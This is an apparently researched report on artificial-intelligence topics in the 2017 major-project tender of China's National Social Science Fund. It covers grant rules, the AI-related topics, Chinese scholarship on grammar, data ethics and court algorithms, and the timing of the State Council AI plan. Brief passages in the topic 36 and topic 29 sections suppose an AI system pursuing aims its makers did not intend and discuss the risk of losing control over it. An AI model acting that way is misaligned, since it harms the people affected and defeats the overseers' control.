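# Artificial intelligence in the 2017 major projects of China's National Social Science Fund

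## What is a major project, and how was the 2017 round run?

The National Social Science Fund (国家社会科学基金) is China's central state fund for research in the humanities and social sciences. Its largest grants are the major projects (重大项目), which last about five years. In each, one senior scholar directs a team on a topic that the fund's office has put out to tender. On 24 July 2017 the office opened bidding on 369 topics. Four days earlier the State Council, China's cabinet, had released a national plan for developing artificial intelligence (AI). Several of the topics dealt with AI, data or the ethics of information, though only one title contains the words "artificial intelligence". How far such a project reflects the scholar's interests or the state's depends a good deal on how the fund picks topics and winners.

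### The fund and its grants

The fund's money comes from the central government's budget, and a leading group for philosophy and social science planning decides how to use it. Under its 2013 management rules for the fund (*国家社会科学基金管理办法*), the group sets priorities, approves the yearly budget and makes the final decision on each grant. The group's office, the National Planning Office (全国哲学社会科学规划办公室), does the daily work of taking in applications, organising expert review, monitoring spending and checking the finished research. The Communist Party's Central Committee decided to establish the office in 1991. It is now called the National Office for Philosophy and Social Sciences and is part of the Party's Publicity Department.

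Most scholars who deal with the fund do so through its annual and youth projects. Annual projects come in two sizes, key (重点) and general (一般). Youth projects are for researchers aged 35 or under. Applicants normally need a doctorate or the rank of associate professor, as Yangzhou University told its staff in 2017. A young researcher with neither can still apply for a youth project if two full professors write in support. Applicants may choose a topic from the fund's guide or propose their own.

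Around 2011 the National Planning Office described major projects as the fund's highest, best-funded and most authoritative class. They began in 2004 as research to inform government policy. The office added a second line for basic theory in 2010 and a third for interdisciplinary work in 2011.

Two universities' 2017 results can be used to estimate how much larger a major project's grant was than other grants. Sun Yat-sen University won 10.4 million yuan for 4 key, 27 general and 18 youth projects (Sun Yat-sen University, *The number of SYSU projects receiving funding from NSSFC in 2017*, 2017). Zhongnan University of Economics and Law won 5.9 million yuan for 2 key, 18 general and 8 youth projects (Lai, *28 Research Projects of Our University Got Project Approvals*, 2017). If general and youth grants were the same size, as they had been in 2011, these totals imply 350,000 yuan for each key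 project and 200,000 yuan for each general or youth project. A standard major project, at 800,000 yuan, would therefore have been worth four general or youth grants.

In these English notices, both universities translate the key projects as "major projects", which can mislead readers. The dates show that this is a mistake, because the National Planning Office released the key project results on 4 July, almost three weeks before the tender for the real major projects opened.

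### From topic to award

The process began in the universities. Yangzhou University asked its departments for suggestions by 10 March 2017 and would submit no more than three topics to the fund. Each topic needed a form and a supporting argument of about 2,000 characters, and it could not repeat a major project that the state already funded. The call was mainly for basic theory, the preservation of Chinese culture, and collections of research material. It also had a smaller opening for interdisciplinary topics that joined the humanities to science, engineering or medicine, where a philosophical project on AI would most naturally fit.

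Proposers also had to accept open competition for any topic that made the list, so a professor could propose a topic and lose the grant to a rival at another university. According to the National Planning Office's description of its practice around 2011, it also collected ideas from government departments, then drafted the list and sent it to the leading group for approval. So the wording of a tender topic may well have started with a scholar, but officials selected it before it was published.

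The National Planning Office published the list on 24 July with its tender announcement, *2017年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标公告* (2017). The 369 topics covered all 26 of the fund's subject areas, among them philosophy, law, economics, history and linguistics. Some topics in the numbered list, the office's *2017年度国家社科基金重大项目招标选题研究方向*, are very narrow, such as one on documents of the communist movement in Nepal and another on the history of Chinese scholarship on the *Analects*. The office of the National Leading Group for Art Science Planning (2017) had announced a separate tender for the arts in January, with 17 topics that are not among the 369.

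Bidders had two months to apply. They filled in a new version of the form, dated July 2017, and their institution checked and stamped it. The bid then went to the province's planning office or to one of a few bodies in Beijing that do the same job for their own systems, such as the Ministry of Education's social science department. These bodies screened the bids and forwarded those that passed. The deadline was 24 September, and paper copies were due three days later.

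The National Planning Office next checked that each bid met the entry conditions and passed the eligible ones to experts, who recommended winners. The office gave no detail about this stage in the announcement. Around 2011 it described a process with two rounds, a review on paper and then an oral defence before a panel, and it may have used the same process in 2017. Bidders could name up to two experts they did not want to review their bid, though the office promised only to consider the request.

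The recommended list went to the leading group. Once the group approved it, the office was to post the names on its website for seven days and, where nobody objected, send the award notices. Under the leading group's general rules, objectors must write under their own names. An unsuccessful applicant can ask once for reconsideration, within 15 days of the results, but not on the ground that they disagree with the reviewers' academic judgement.

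### Who could win

The most important restriction was that the National Planning Office refused any bid on a topic outside its list. Jilin University's *Notice on 2017 National Social Science Fund Major Project Bidding* (2017) repeated this condition to the university's departments. This is the sharpest difference from the annual projects. A philosopher who wanted to study the moral status of robots could put that title on an application for a general project, but for a major project had to find the nearest published topic and build the bid around it. Bidders still had considerable freedom within a topic, because many titles are a single broad phrase and bidders designed the questions, the method and the division of labour.

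The office accepted bids only from institutions, not individuals. Central ministries, universities, Party schools, academies of social sciences and military research institutes could all bid. Several institutions could bid together if one acted as the responsible institution, which holds the grant and is accountable for it.

Each team had exactly one chief expert (首席专家), roughly a principal investigator, who had to hold a full professorship or equivalent title, or a leading official post at the level of department or bureau director or higher. The younger researchers who can win youth projects could therefore join a team but not lead one.

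Other rules limited how many projects one scholar could take part in. Scholars could not bid as chief expert if they were in charge of an unfinished major project from this fund or another national scheme, or if they had applied that year for the Ministry of Education's equivalent grant. A chief expert could enter only one bid and could not take part in any other. Sub-project leaders, who needed at least an associate professor's rank, could also take part in only one bid, and ordinary team members could take part in at most two.

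The office also warned bidders against designs that tried to cover everything, and set a normal maximum of five sub-projects, each with one leader. Large editions of texts, book series and databases could have more. Applicants seem to have treated the maximum as a target, since both projects that Liaoning University (2017) won, one on editions of *Journey to the West* and one on the industrial north-east, have five sub-projects.

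Projects faced political checks before and after an award. The National Planning Office told the responsible institution and the chief expert to check a bid's political direction and academic quality before submitting it. Provincial offices then vetted the topic's design, the chief expert, the team and their earlier publications. Under the leading group's rules, reviewers judge political direction alongside originality, practical value and feasibility. The office cancels a funded project if its results, including interim ones, have "serious political problems". The project's leader must then return the money and is barred from the fund for five years.

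The leading group did not define that phrase in the rules, so it is hard to tell how much the checks constrained a project on, for example, data ethics. Under the rules, several bodies had to check a bid's politics, starting with the bidder's own employer. A scholar with a politically doubtful idea had good reason to drop it early, and the results don't show ideas dropped at that stage.

### The money and the timetable

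The usual grant was 800,000 yuan, and in principle the office would make one award per topic. At that rate, awards for all 369 topics would have cost 295.2 million yuan, the maximum for standard grants alone. Applicants with unusually long or expensive projects, or large databases, could submit their own budgets and receive more money after an evaluation two years in. Some awards were smaller than usual. Lai (2017) reported in *The Major Project of National Social Science Fund* that Zhongnan University of Economics and Law received 600,000 yuan for a study of how to account for the sharing economy.

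Under the Ministry of Finance's 2016 rules on grant money, *国家社会科学基金项目资金管理办法*, the responsible institution could take overheads of up to 30 per cent of the first 500,000 yuan and 20 per cent of the next band. On a grant of 800,000 yuan, that comes to 210,000 (150,000 plus 60,000), part of which could return to the researchers as performance pay. This would leave 590,000 yuan for books, data, travel, equipment, outside experts, printing and the wages of students and assistants. Over five years, that is 118,000 yuan a year, enough to support a group of professors who already draw salaries, along with some travel and a few graduate students, but not a laboratory.

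The office also withheld part of each grant until it had accepted the final results, and projects that failed this final review did not receive the rest.

The normal term was about five years, though large projects could finish in stages. A team that started at the end of 2017 was therefore due to finish around the end of 2022. The leading group allows extensions of up to one year for applied research and two for basic research, with longer ones only by special permission, so a theoretical project could run to the end of 2024 even without serious problems. Outside experts review the final work, usually with names hidden on both sides, and the team may not publish it until the office has accepted it. The team may publish articles earlier unless they touch on state secrets or important sensitive questions, so a project's journal papers can appear years before its book.

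### The award list

The National Planning Office published the results on 17 November 2017. Lai gives that date for the announcement on the office's website, and Nanchang University's *Good News* (2017) gives it for the formal issue of the list of approved projects. Liaoning University dates its two awards to 15 November but does not explain what happened on that day. The difference matters little, and 17 November is the better date because two universities report it independently. If the list of 17 November was the final one, the seven-day posting had begun by the 10th, and the eligibility check, the expert review and the leading group's approval were all completed less than seven weeks after the deadline.

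The number of awards is less certain. None of the universities that announced awards gives a national total, and 369 is only the number of topics on offer. Around 2011, the National Planning Office said it preferred making no award for a major project to making a poor one, so some topics may have gone unfilled. The words "in principle" also allowed the office to make two awards on one topic.

The universities' own counts give an idea of how the projects were spread. Sun Yat-sen University won ten, the third most in the country after Renmin University of China and Tsinghua University, according to its *10 SYSU projects approved as Major Projects*. Ten would be under 3 per cent of a full list of 369. All of Jiangxi province had five, three of them at Nanchang University.

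A topic's place in the July list shows only that scholars could bid on it. Proof of a grant has to come from the award list, the winning institution, or the award number, which begins with 17ZDA in this round. These numbers are fairly easy to find because the fund requires grant holders to acknowledge its support whenever they publish.

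## Which projects dealt with AI, and who led them?

Two of the 369 topics were about artificial intelligence, one on a kind of formal grammar for use in AI and the other on the philosophy of an "intelligent revolution". Two more, on the ethics of exploiting information and on big data in the courts, were the closest on the list to the ethics and law of AI. The universities' award announcements do not link a winner to any of the four topics, so the project leaders are unconfirmed.

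### What the titles contain

The National Planning Office published the topics as titles, without summaries, subject labels or the names of the scholars who had suggested them. The wording of the titles is the main evidence of what the office wanted, and searching them with different keywords gives very different results.

| Term | Number of titles | Topic numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) | 1 | 35 |
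| 智能 (intelligence, intelligent) | 2 | 35, 36 |
| 大数据 (big data) | 12 | 5, 29, 67, 94, 95, 117, 128, 278, 313, 321, 363, 366 |
| 计算 (computing) | 3 | 35, 37, 320 |
| 网络 (network, online) | 4 | 34, 105, 142, 325 |
| 互联网 (internet) | 3 | 58, 59, 60 |
| 伦理 (ethics) | 4 | 27, 28, 29, 30 |
| 算法 (algorithm) or 机器人 (robot) | 0 | none |

A search for the full term "artificial intelligence" finds the grammar topic but misses the philosophical one, whose title has only the shorter word 智能. A search for "data" (数据) is too broad. It returns 41 titles, 28 of them because the project would build a database (数据库), such as one of Han dynasty bronzes or Ming dynasty prices.

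Even "big data" in a title is a poor guide to whether a project dealt with AI. The phrase appears in 12 titles, as many as mention the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure and trade programme. In seven of the 12 it only gives context, as in "in the big-data era" or "against the background of big data". These include topics on the economic cost of smog, the regulation of health insurance and the archiving of government records. Four other titles treat big data as a source of evidence, including one on the dances of Silk Road minorities and one on the football industry. Only the title on the courts gives big data as much weight as the rest of the topic.

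No title contains both "ethics" and "intelligence". The four ethics topics were the history of Marxist ethical thought, people's ethical attitudes to public events, the exploitation of information, and biobanks (stores of biological samples). A philosopher who wanted a major project on the ethics of AI therefore had to choose a broader topic, such as the one on information or the one on the intelligent revolution.

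### Which topics count

Two topics can reasonably be counted as dealing with AI, because AI is their subject or their purpose. This excludes topics that only use AI as a tool or that mention data to describe the current era.

Topic 35, the only one in the round whose title names AI, is on combinatory categorial grammar "for computer artificial intelligence". In this kind of grammar, each word has a category that determines what it can combine with. The verb "sleeps", for instance, needs a noun phrase on its left, and the two together make a sentence. Each combination also builds part of a logical formula, so a program that works out a sentence's structure also gets a representation of its meaning. The topic is about AI, but it belongs to logic and linguistics and has no evident connection with AI's ethics, regulation or effects on society.

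Topic 36, on philosophical research into the intelligent revolution and the prospect of humanity's "deep technologisation" (深度科技化), covers those effects much better. The title does not define "deep technologisation", which could cover anything from automated work to technical changes to the human body. A bidder could have built a project on machine consciousness, employment or moral responsibility under this topic.

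No topic in ethics or law would pass this test, so in those fields a topic also qualifies if its main question is how people should use or limit large-scale data processing. The machine-learning systems of 2017 depended on data at that scale, and many of the moral and legal problems overlap. These two topics are still about data, though, so it would be wrong to combine them with the other two and report four AI projects.

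Topic 29 easily meets the looser test. It is on "ethical constraint mechanisms" for exploiting the value of information in a big-data environment, meaning how to restrain those who profit from other people's data. The project could cover the profiling and recommendation systems that companies train on users' behaviour, or it could be a study of consent and the sale of personal records that hardly involves AI.

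Topic 128, on big data and the modernisation of the trial system and trial capacity, has the weakest link to AI of the four. A project on this topic could study software that suggests sentences to judges, but it could also study how to improve court statistics. The topic is included mainly because it is the only law topic about data.

The list groups topics on similar subjects, so its order gives a fair idea of which titles belong to law. Topics 123 to 143, which run from constitutional documents to religious affairs, all concern law. Three of these 21 are about maritime power or security, and two are about corruption and the pursuit of fugitives abroad. Cross-border e-commerce and online financial crime also appear, but no title mentions AI, algorithms, automated decisions or driverless vehicles. Legal scholars interested in any of these four subjects had no obvious major topic to bid on.

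### Topics near the line

Six other topics have some claim to be included. All six are out, for different reasons:

- Topic 34, the logic of information flow in social networks, is about how information passes between members of a network, with no sign that any of them is a machine.
- Topic 37, the scientific and philosophical revolution of "soft computing", is the closest call. Soft computing is a family of methods that tolerate imprecision, and it usually includes neural networks. The title presents it as a revolution in computing, however, and does not mention intelligence.
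- Topic 38, the effect of data science on the transformation of the social sciences, is about how scholars do research.
- Topic 105, a system of network governance under China's "overall national security outlook", is about control of the internet.
- Topic 117, predicting antisocial behaviour from big data, would probably use machine learning and raises obvious ethical problems. The title asks for the predictions, though, and not for a study of whether anyone should make them.
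- Topic 320, judging academic papers with cognitive computing (software modelled on human thought), uses something close to AI as a tool for evaluating research.

If AI is defined by its methods rather than its name, there is good reason to count soft computing as a third AI topic. The case for including the other five topics is weaker.

Six of these ten topics (four core and six borderline) are in philosophy. The philosophy titles appear to run from topic 13 to topic 41, with five on computing in a row from 34 to 38. AI and related subjects were a tiny part of the round but made up about a fifth of the 29 philosophy topics. The rest of the philosophy list includes histories of Confucian thought, studies in aesthetics, and translations of Nietzsche, William James and Max Scheler.

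The titles show what the office asked for, but not necessarily what the teams studied, because bidders designed their own questions. The team that won the data ethics project may have written mostly about AI, while the team that won the soft computing project may have written about fuzzy logic. The only way to find out is to read the projects' publications.

### Chief experts and institutions

The table sets out the four core topics. The subject areas are inferred from each topic's place in the list.

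| Topic | Chinese title | English title | Subject area | Award number, chief expert and responsible institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 面向计算机人工智能的组合范畴语法研究 | Combinatory categorial grammar for computer artificial intelligence | Philosophy (logic) | Unconfirmed |
| 36 | 智能革命与人类深度科技化前景的哲学研究 | Philosophical research on the intelligent revolution and the prospect of humanity's deep technologisation | Philosophy (science and technology) | Unconfirmed |
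| 29 | 大数据环境下信息价值开发的伦理约束机制研究 | Ethical constraint mechanisms for exploiting the value of information in a big-data environment | Philosophy (ethics) | Unconfirmed |
| 128 | 大数据与审判体系和审判能力现代化研究 | Big data and the modernisation of the trial system and trial capacity | Law | Unconfirmed |

University announcements that include project titles can show which topics a university won. Liaoning University's project on *Journey to the West* appears to correspond to topic 275, and the sharing-economy study at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law to topic 92. But Sun Yat-sen University announced its ten awards without naming the projects. It ranked third, so the top three universities must have held about 30 awards or more together, and any of the four core topics could be among these.

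Reputation is not a reliable way to identify the missing project leaders, because the competition was open and the obvious candidate could lose. This applies even to topics 29 and 36, where a well-known specialist would be a natural guess because China had a fairly small circle of senior philosophers working on AI and data ethics in 2017.

Topic numbers don't help either. A project on topic 36 may not have the award number 17ZDA036, because the two series would stop matching after a single topic with no winner or with two. Funding notes in journal articles are better evidence, as they can link an award number to a project title. But members of a team may acknowledge the same grant, so an author who quotes the number may be a sub-project leader or a doctoral student rather than the chief expert.

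The National Planning Office intended to make one award for each of the four topics, so there were most likely four projects with four chief experts. But it is unconfirmed whether any topic had two winners or none.

### How large a share of the round?

The four core topics made up 1.1 per cent of the list and would have cost 3.2 million yuan, assuming one award each at the usual rate of 800,000 yuan. The two AI topics among them made up 0.5 per cent and would have cost 1.6 million yuan. Adding all six borderline topics to the four core topics would bring the total to 2.7 per cent of the list and 8 million yuan.

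A later count suggests that such a low figure is about right. Wuhan University Library's 2021 survey of AI papers and grants in the humanities and social sciences, *人文社科领域人工智能研究论文及基金项目分析*, found 232 AI-related projects under the fund from 2017 to 2021. Sixteen were major projects, an average of four a year from 2017 to 2020, as the 2021 major awards were not yet out. The survey also found that AI-related projects of all kinds increased steadily over the period, with a surge in 2020, so the number of major projects in 2017 was probably below the average.

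General and youth projects accounted for 202 of the 232, or 87 per cent. Scholars could apply for these smaller grants without waiting for the office to list AI as a topic. Law was among the leading subjects in the Wuhan University Library count, along with management, journalism and communication, and philosophy. So legal scholars did win money from the fund to study AI in these years, even though no law topic in the 2017 tender mentioned it.

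## What did the projects study and publish?

Only one known publication carries an award number from any of the four core projects. It is a 2018 article on logic and language processing, not on ethics or AI safety. Chinese scholars also wrote a good deal about the subjects of the other three projects. Their work gives a fair idea of the debates the teams were joining, but it either lists another grant or has no confirmed link to these projects. The sub-projects, completion and final grades of all four projects are unconfirmed.

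### Grammar for computers (topic 35)

The one credited article is by the logicians Zou Chongli and Chen Peng (2018), who acknowledge major project 17ZDA027 in *Interdisciplinary Study Between Logic, Linguistics and Computing*. Their funding note doesn't include the project's title, but the grant is almost certainly the one for topic 35, because their main example is combinatory categorial grammar and they end with a plan to extend it. Zou, who was president of the Chinese Logic Society, is an obvious candidate for chief expert, though the note doesn't include the leader's name.

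The award for topic 35 was numbered 27. If the National Planning Office numbered its awards in topic order, at least eight of the first 34 topics had no winner.

The grammar's inventor, Steedman, in *Combinatory Categorial Grammar*, puts everything specific to a language, including its word order, into the entries for individual words. A few general rules then combine the words. The verb "sleeps" has the category S\NP, in which S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase and the backslash for "on the left". The rule that joins the verb to its noun phrase is Y X\Y → X, where X and Y can be any categories. With NP for Y and S for X, it produces a sentence:

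| Expression | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | NP | mary |
| sleeps | S\NP | λx.sleep(x) |
| Mary sleeps | S | sleep(mary) |

The formula λx.sleep(x) is a function with a gap for whoever is sleeping, and the rule puts Mary in the gap.

A forward slash, as in X/Y, means that the word combines with a phrase on its right instead. A Chinese verb can need both kinds of slash. *面向AI新时代的多模态组合范畴语法* (Luo 2023) gives the example of 死, "to die". It normally has the category S\NP, like "sleeps". But in 王冕死了父亲 (literally "Wang Mian died father") it means "lost", and its category is (S\NP)/NP. It first combines with "father" on its right, which leaves S\NP, and then with "Wang Mian" on its left to make a sentence. A computer therefore needs two entries for the same verb.

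Common words have very many entries. Before the 2017 round, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had converted an existing collection of parsed Chinese sentences into this grammar under an earlier major project. Zou and Chen report that the converted collection covers 25,694 sentences and 46,085 different words. The particle 的, which often links a description to a noun, has 181 categories there.

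Zou and Chen use this collection to argue that linguists who work from real texts need logicians' rules, because a few rules can generate endless sentences and no dictionary can list them all. Logicians in turn need the linguists' records of how each word behaves, because they have traditionally given each word a single category, which fails for a word like 的. Combinatory categorial grammar combines a large dictionary with a small set of rules, and it can be fast. Researchers at a 2009 workshop at Johns Hopkins University used it to analyse more than 100 Wikipedia sentences a second.

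Zou and Chen admit that this test covered only sentence structure, and the Chinese collections still had no program that could analyse new sentences. They planned to add meanings by matching each of more than a thousand instances of grammar rules with rules of interpretation, then build software to work out both the structure and the meaning of Chinese sentences. The journal received the article in February 2018, three months after the award, so it is best read as a statement of the team's plans.

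Some of the difficulties were already known. Yao Congjun and Zou (2014) had found in *组合范畴语法产生和发展的动因探析* that the standard grammar could not handle Chinese sentences that open with their topic, as in "this book, I have read", and proposed an extra rule and category for such sentences.

Luo also objects that the grammar generates many ungrammatical sentences along with the good ones, and that its rules were designed mainly around English and Dutch. It handles quantities badly too. "Two teachers marked six assignments" can mean that they marked six together, that each marked six, or that both marked the same six, but Luo finds that the standard grammar produces only the first reading. Luo recommends a newer version that limits where each rule can apply and represents quantities better.

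Neural networks posed a more serious problem for the project. Luo acknowledges that they had overtaken its programs at some tasks that involve extracting meaning. In *Theoretical Reflections on Linguistic Studies Against the Background of AI Great Leap Forward*, Yuan Yulin (2023) concludes more broadly from ChatGPT that large models can learn the statistical patterns of a language given enough data and computing power. He wants linguists to adopt similar methods, but also thinks that using language well requires a body and contact with the physical world.

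Luo replies that deep learning does not really learn syntax and does poorly on rare constructions. This argument is much less persuasive now that language models write fluent Chinese. A better argument for the grammar is that a person can check every step of a derivation, which is very hard to do with a neural network.

It is unclear how much of the plan the team carried out. Luo cites a 2022 book by Chen on Chinese combinatory categorial grammar. The date fits the project's five-year term, but it is unconfirmed whether the project funded the book. Luo also says Chinese researchers were still building their collection of parsed sentences and had done too little analysis of meaning, so the combined resource that Zou and Chen wanted had probably not appeared by early 2023.

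### Living with intelligent machines (topic 36)

Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has written on much the same questions as topic 36. His link to the grant is unconfirmed, so his articles may not reflect the project's conclusions.

The phrase "deep technologisation" has no confirmed definition from the project. The closest published account is Cheng Sumei's *A Deep Inquest into Human Nature Resulting from the Artificial Intelligent Revolution* (2024), which distinguishes between the technologisation of the body and of the mind. Gene editing and brain-computer interfaces change the body, which raises the question of where a person's body ends. The internet, big data and wearable devices change people's mental lives, including what they enjoy and how they judge their own worth. Cheng also thinks intelligent machines will change work so much that people will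 have to reconsider what they mean by freedom, labour and success.

On this reading, technologisation is "deep" when a technology changes the person who uses it as well as the task. A washing machine, by contrast, saves labour but does little to change its owner's idea of a successful life. But Cheng's article lists a grant from the 2021 round, so it is not an output of topic 36, and the 2017 team may have used the phrase differently.

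Duan's own work is more about how institutions use technology to manage people. *Ethical Calibration for an Intelligent Analysis Society* (Duan, 2022) describes a society that runs on using data and algorithms to analyse human behaviour. He thinks this society has arrived quietly, before anyone has properly examined the values behind it. He calls those values dataism, roughly the belief that data is the best guide to the world and to people.

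His later writing on general AI, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, is more optimistic. In *走向通用人工智能之路与人类智能的可塑性重建* (2024), Duan argues that language models have made general AI a goal developers can keep getting closer to. The models learn from human data and develop through contact with people, so he describes AI as a mirror of human intelligence. He thinks philosophers should worry less about AI harming people or confining human nature, and instead ask how human intelligence can become more "plastic", or adaptable.

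This view has some merit, since people have adapted to earlier technologies and a philosophy made up only of warnings would be little help to someone who works with AI every day. But adaptability does not address the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. A more adaptable population might use such a system better but be no more able to stop it.

Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, gives another reason for doubt. He expects breaks in AI's development and criticises the idea that it will move smoothly from today's narrow systems to general AI and then to superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. One break comes when AI changes from a tool into an agent, and another when superintelligent agents become knowers in their own right. Yang is criticising a general view, not Duan in particular, but his objection applies to Duan's picture of a goal that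 gets steadily closer. If Yang is right, experience with today's models may be poor preparation for later systems.

Both articles deal directly with advanced AI, so they are more relevant to the question of control than any other work on the four topics. Neither has a confirmed link to the 2017 round.

### Data and its limits (topic 29)

A project on the ethics of exploiting information also criticized dataism. In *Ethical Risk and Comprehensive Management of Information Value Development*, Lin Aijun and Chen Yixin (2020) write that its supporters claim everything can be learned from numbers, so a machine's decisions become more objective as it receives more data.

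They disagree because people decide what data to record and how an algorithm should use it. If the data contains a prejudice, the algorithm can repeat it, and users may not notice because the result looks neutral. Their examples come from China's response to COVID-19. Some of the data was false or had no clear source, and Lin and Chen think that prejudice against people from Wuhan affected how data was collected and stored. They also worry that people were relying on algorithms instead of thinking for themselves.

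These examples refute the claim that everything can be learned from numbers. But Lin and Chen don't compare the algorithms' decisions with those officials would have made without them, so the examples don't show that the algorithms' decisions were worse. There is also a reasonable case for more data, because, as Zuo Weimin (2018) points out in *迈向大数据法律研究*, data covering nearly every case avoids many of the errors that come from studying a small sample. Full coverage would not, however, correct a prejudice that affects all the records.

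One alternative to dataism starts from the rights of the people whom the data describes. The title of a 2018 article by the philosopher Li Lun contrasts dataism with this "rights-based data ethics". In *Research on the Ethical Constraint Mechanism for Information Value Development*, first published in 2021, Yang Danxiu (2023) lists four such rights: to give informed consent, to keep information private, to have it deleted, and to move it between services. Yang proposes protecting them through law, industry self-regulation, better public understanding and changes to the algorithms.

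Consent is the weakest part of this approach. Yang notes that apps often make access to a user's location or contacts a condition of service, so a user who agrees may not have had much choice. Lin and Chen discuss China's health codes, which used personal and travel information during the epidemic to sort people into green, yellow and red. A red code meant 14 days of isolation. Lin and Chen accept that individual rights should give way to public health in such a case, but they are more concerned that another organisation may later use the data for a new purpose without telling anyone.

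For this reason Lin and Chen put more weight on how organisations design and run their systems. They say developers should build in values such as privacy and fairness from the start, try to predict harms, consult the people affected and revise the system in response. They also mention a proposal for a third party to run an independent "oversight algorithm" that monitors the main one. This would help only if the third party had the access and authority to act on what it found.

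None of this can be credited to the project. Lin and Chen acknowledge a 2018 grant on news ethics and law in the age of AI. Yang's title is nearly the same as the tender topic's, with "the age of artificial intelligence" in place of "a big-data environment", but the similarity does not show that the project funded Yang's work.

The same caution applies to Li Lun and Sun Baoxue's paper on AI ethics, whose funding is unconfirmed. They divide the field into moral philosophy, moral algorithms, design ethics and social ethics. Moral philosophy covers whether a machine can be responsible for anything, and moral algorithms covers writing moral rules into programs. Design ethics concerns the duties of developers, and social ethics the effects of AI on everyone else. The parts overlap, since a biased hiring program is a problem of both design and social ethics. Topic 29 covered only some of this field.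 Its title is about the use of information, which falls mainly under design and social ethics, so a team could have completed it without asking whether machines can be moral agents.

Loss of control receives little attention in this literature. Yang mentions warnings that superintelligence could threaten human survival, but replies that people set an algorithm's goals and that algorithms have no will to destroy humanity. But a system could cause great harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal, even without any wish to do harm. Lin and Chen ask who would hold the "master switch" when people and intelligent machines work together. They suggest building values and legal rules into algorithms to keep them under control, but do not explain how to check whether this works.

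### Algorithms in the courts (topic 128)

No known publication describes what the topic 128 project proposed for Chinese courts or what limits it would have placed on machine judgment. Judges and legal scholars did publish on both questions, and their work suggests that the topic involved AI more than its title implies.

A team studying court modernisation in 2017 would have had trouble avoiding AI, at least in Shanghai. The best evidence comes from Cui Yadong, who was president of the Shanghai High People's Court in October 2017, while the bids were under review. In *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*, Cui (2017) described how the city's courts were moving from big data to AI, and presented this as part of modernising "the trial system and trial capacity", the same phrase as in the tender topic.

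Legal scholars were less sure how to use the data. Zuo thinks many of them mistook any large or well-organised set of records for big data and analysed it with poor methods. He recommends better statistics, careful use of machine learning and continued use of smaller datasets. Zuo and Wang (2020), in *Judicial Big Data and Big-Data-Based Legal Research in China*, also warn that China Judgements Online, the main public database of court decisions, creates difficulties for such research. The same difficulties could affect court software that learns from published judgments. For example, if the database left out certain kinds of case, the software might mislead judges about the normal sentence.

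By 2024 plans for court technology had become much more ambitious. Jia Yu's *论数字法院* ("On Digital Courts", 2024) proposes that courts break down their data, build models from it and add these to the systems judges use every day. The models would help with cases, continuously check the quality of the courts' work, warn of risks, and support public services and court administration.

Jia says that judges must still make the decisions, judicial data must be secure, and the models must be reliable. The first limit is the most important for machine judgment because it rules out a program that gives verdicts by itself. But it may be weaker in practice than it sounds, because if the same system recommends an outcome and reports unusual decisions to a judge's superiors, the judge has a good reason to follow the recommendation even when it is wrong. A stronger rule would protect judges who explain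 why they depart from the software's advice.

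## Did the national AI plan shape the round?

The plan probably didn't shape the list of topics. Universities were collecting proposals months before the State Council released the plan, and the National Planning Office had listed similar subjects for smaller grants in 2016. The plan may have influenced the bids, because it was available during the two months teams had to write them. Its effect was still hard to see a year later, when only two of the 364 topics in the 2018 tender had "artificial intelligence" in the title, neither in philosophy or law.

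### What the State Council wanted

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (新一代人工智能发展规划, 2017) is mainly a programme for technology and industry. Its goal for 2030 was to make China a major world centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan also set targets for ethics and law. The first ethical norms and regulations in some areas were due by 2020. The beginnings of a full system of laws, norms and policies were due by 2025, along with the ability to assess and control the safety of AI, and a more complete system was due by 2030.

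The instructions on law are the most specific. The State Council called for research on civil and criminal liability, privacy, property and the secure use of information. It also wanted a way to trace failures and hold someone accountable for them. It gave priority to driverless cars and service robots because they were closest to widespread use. It also called for clarity about the "legal subject" of AI and the related rights and duties. This could mean deciding which person or company answers for a machine, or whether a machine can have legal status.

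The State Council wanted an ethical framework for cooperation between people and machines, a code of conduct for designers, and better assessment of AI's possible harms and benefits. It also called for international research on supervising robots and on "robot alienation" (机器人异化), which it did not define. It wanted regulators to focus on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

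The State Council gave the National Social Science Fund no role in its AI plan. It told the natural science fund to support interdisciplinary AI research, and placed the study of AI's economic and social effects in a new science and technology programme. The disciplines it wanted to combine with AI include sociology and law but not philosophy.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | The National Planning Office issues its guide to topics for the 2017 annual projects |
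| 10 March 2017 | One university's deadline for proposing major project topics |
| 8 July 2017 | Date on the AI Development Plan |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council releases the plan |
| 24 July 2017 | The tender opens |
| 24 September 2017 | Bidding closes |

The university's deadline fell four months before the date on the plan, which is strong evidence that the topics did not come from the plan. The National Planning Office's guide of December 2016 is even stronger evidence, because one of its philosophy entries was 智能革命的哲学研究, "philosophical research on the intelligent revolution". Topic 36 in the July tender has the same wording, with a phrase about humanity's "deep technologisation" added in the middle. The guide also included the logical foundations of AI, the sociology of AI and a study of robots as librarians.

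The other three core topics had precedents too. The guide had entries on judicial big data in the management of civil trials, which is close to topic 128, and on personal data protection, which overlaps with topic 29. Topic 35 followed work on the same grammar under an earlier major project.

The State Council released the plan on a Thursday and the tender opened the following Monday, so the office had only one full working day after the release to choose or reword topics. The list also needed the leading group's approval. Officials may have seen the plan earlier, since it was already 16 days old when the tender opened. But if they had revised the list to match the plan, they would probably have used its signature phrase, "new-generation artificial intelligence", which is in none of the 369 titles.

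Two topics resemble passages in the plan. The State Council wanted progress on the "grammatical logic" of natural language, which fairly describes topic 35. It also wanted courts to use AI to gather evidence, analyse cases and read legal documents, and so make "the trial system and trial capacity" intelligent. The title of topic 128 contains the same phrase, but so does Cui's article on the Shanghai courts, so the phrase may have been common in court reform. Neither resemblance outweighs the evidence of earlier work on both subjects.

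Earlier government policy may still have influenced the round. In the plan, the State Council refers to an existing three-year programme for "Internet Plus" AI, so officials were promoting the technology before July 2017. Scholars may have proposed AI topics partly for that reason.

### What bidders could do with the plan

Bidders had more opportunity to respond to the plan. The National Planning Office told them to explain the value and significance of their topic, and the plan was an obvious thing to cite. A team bidding on topic 36 could also have built a sub-project around one of the State Council's questions, such as how people and machines should share responsibility.

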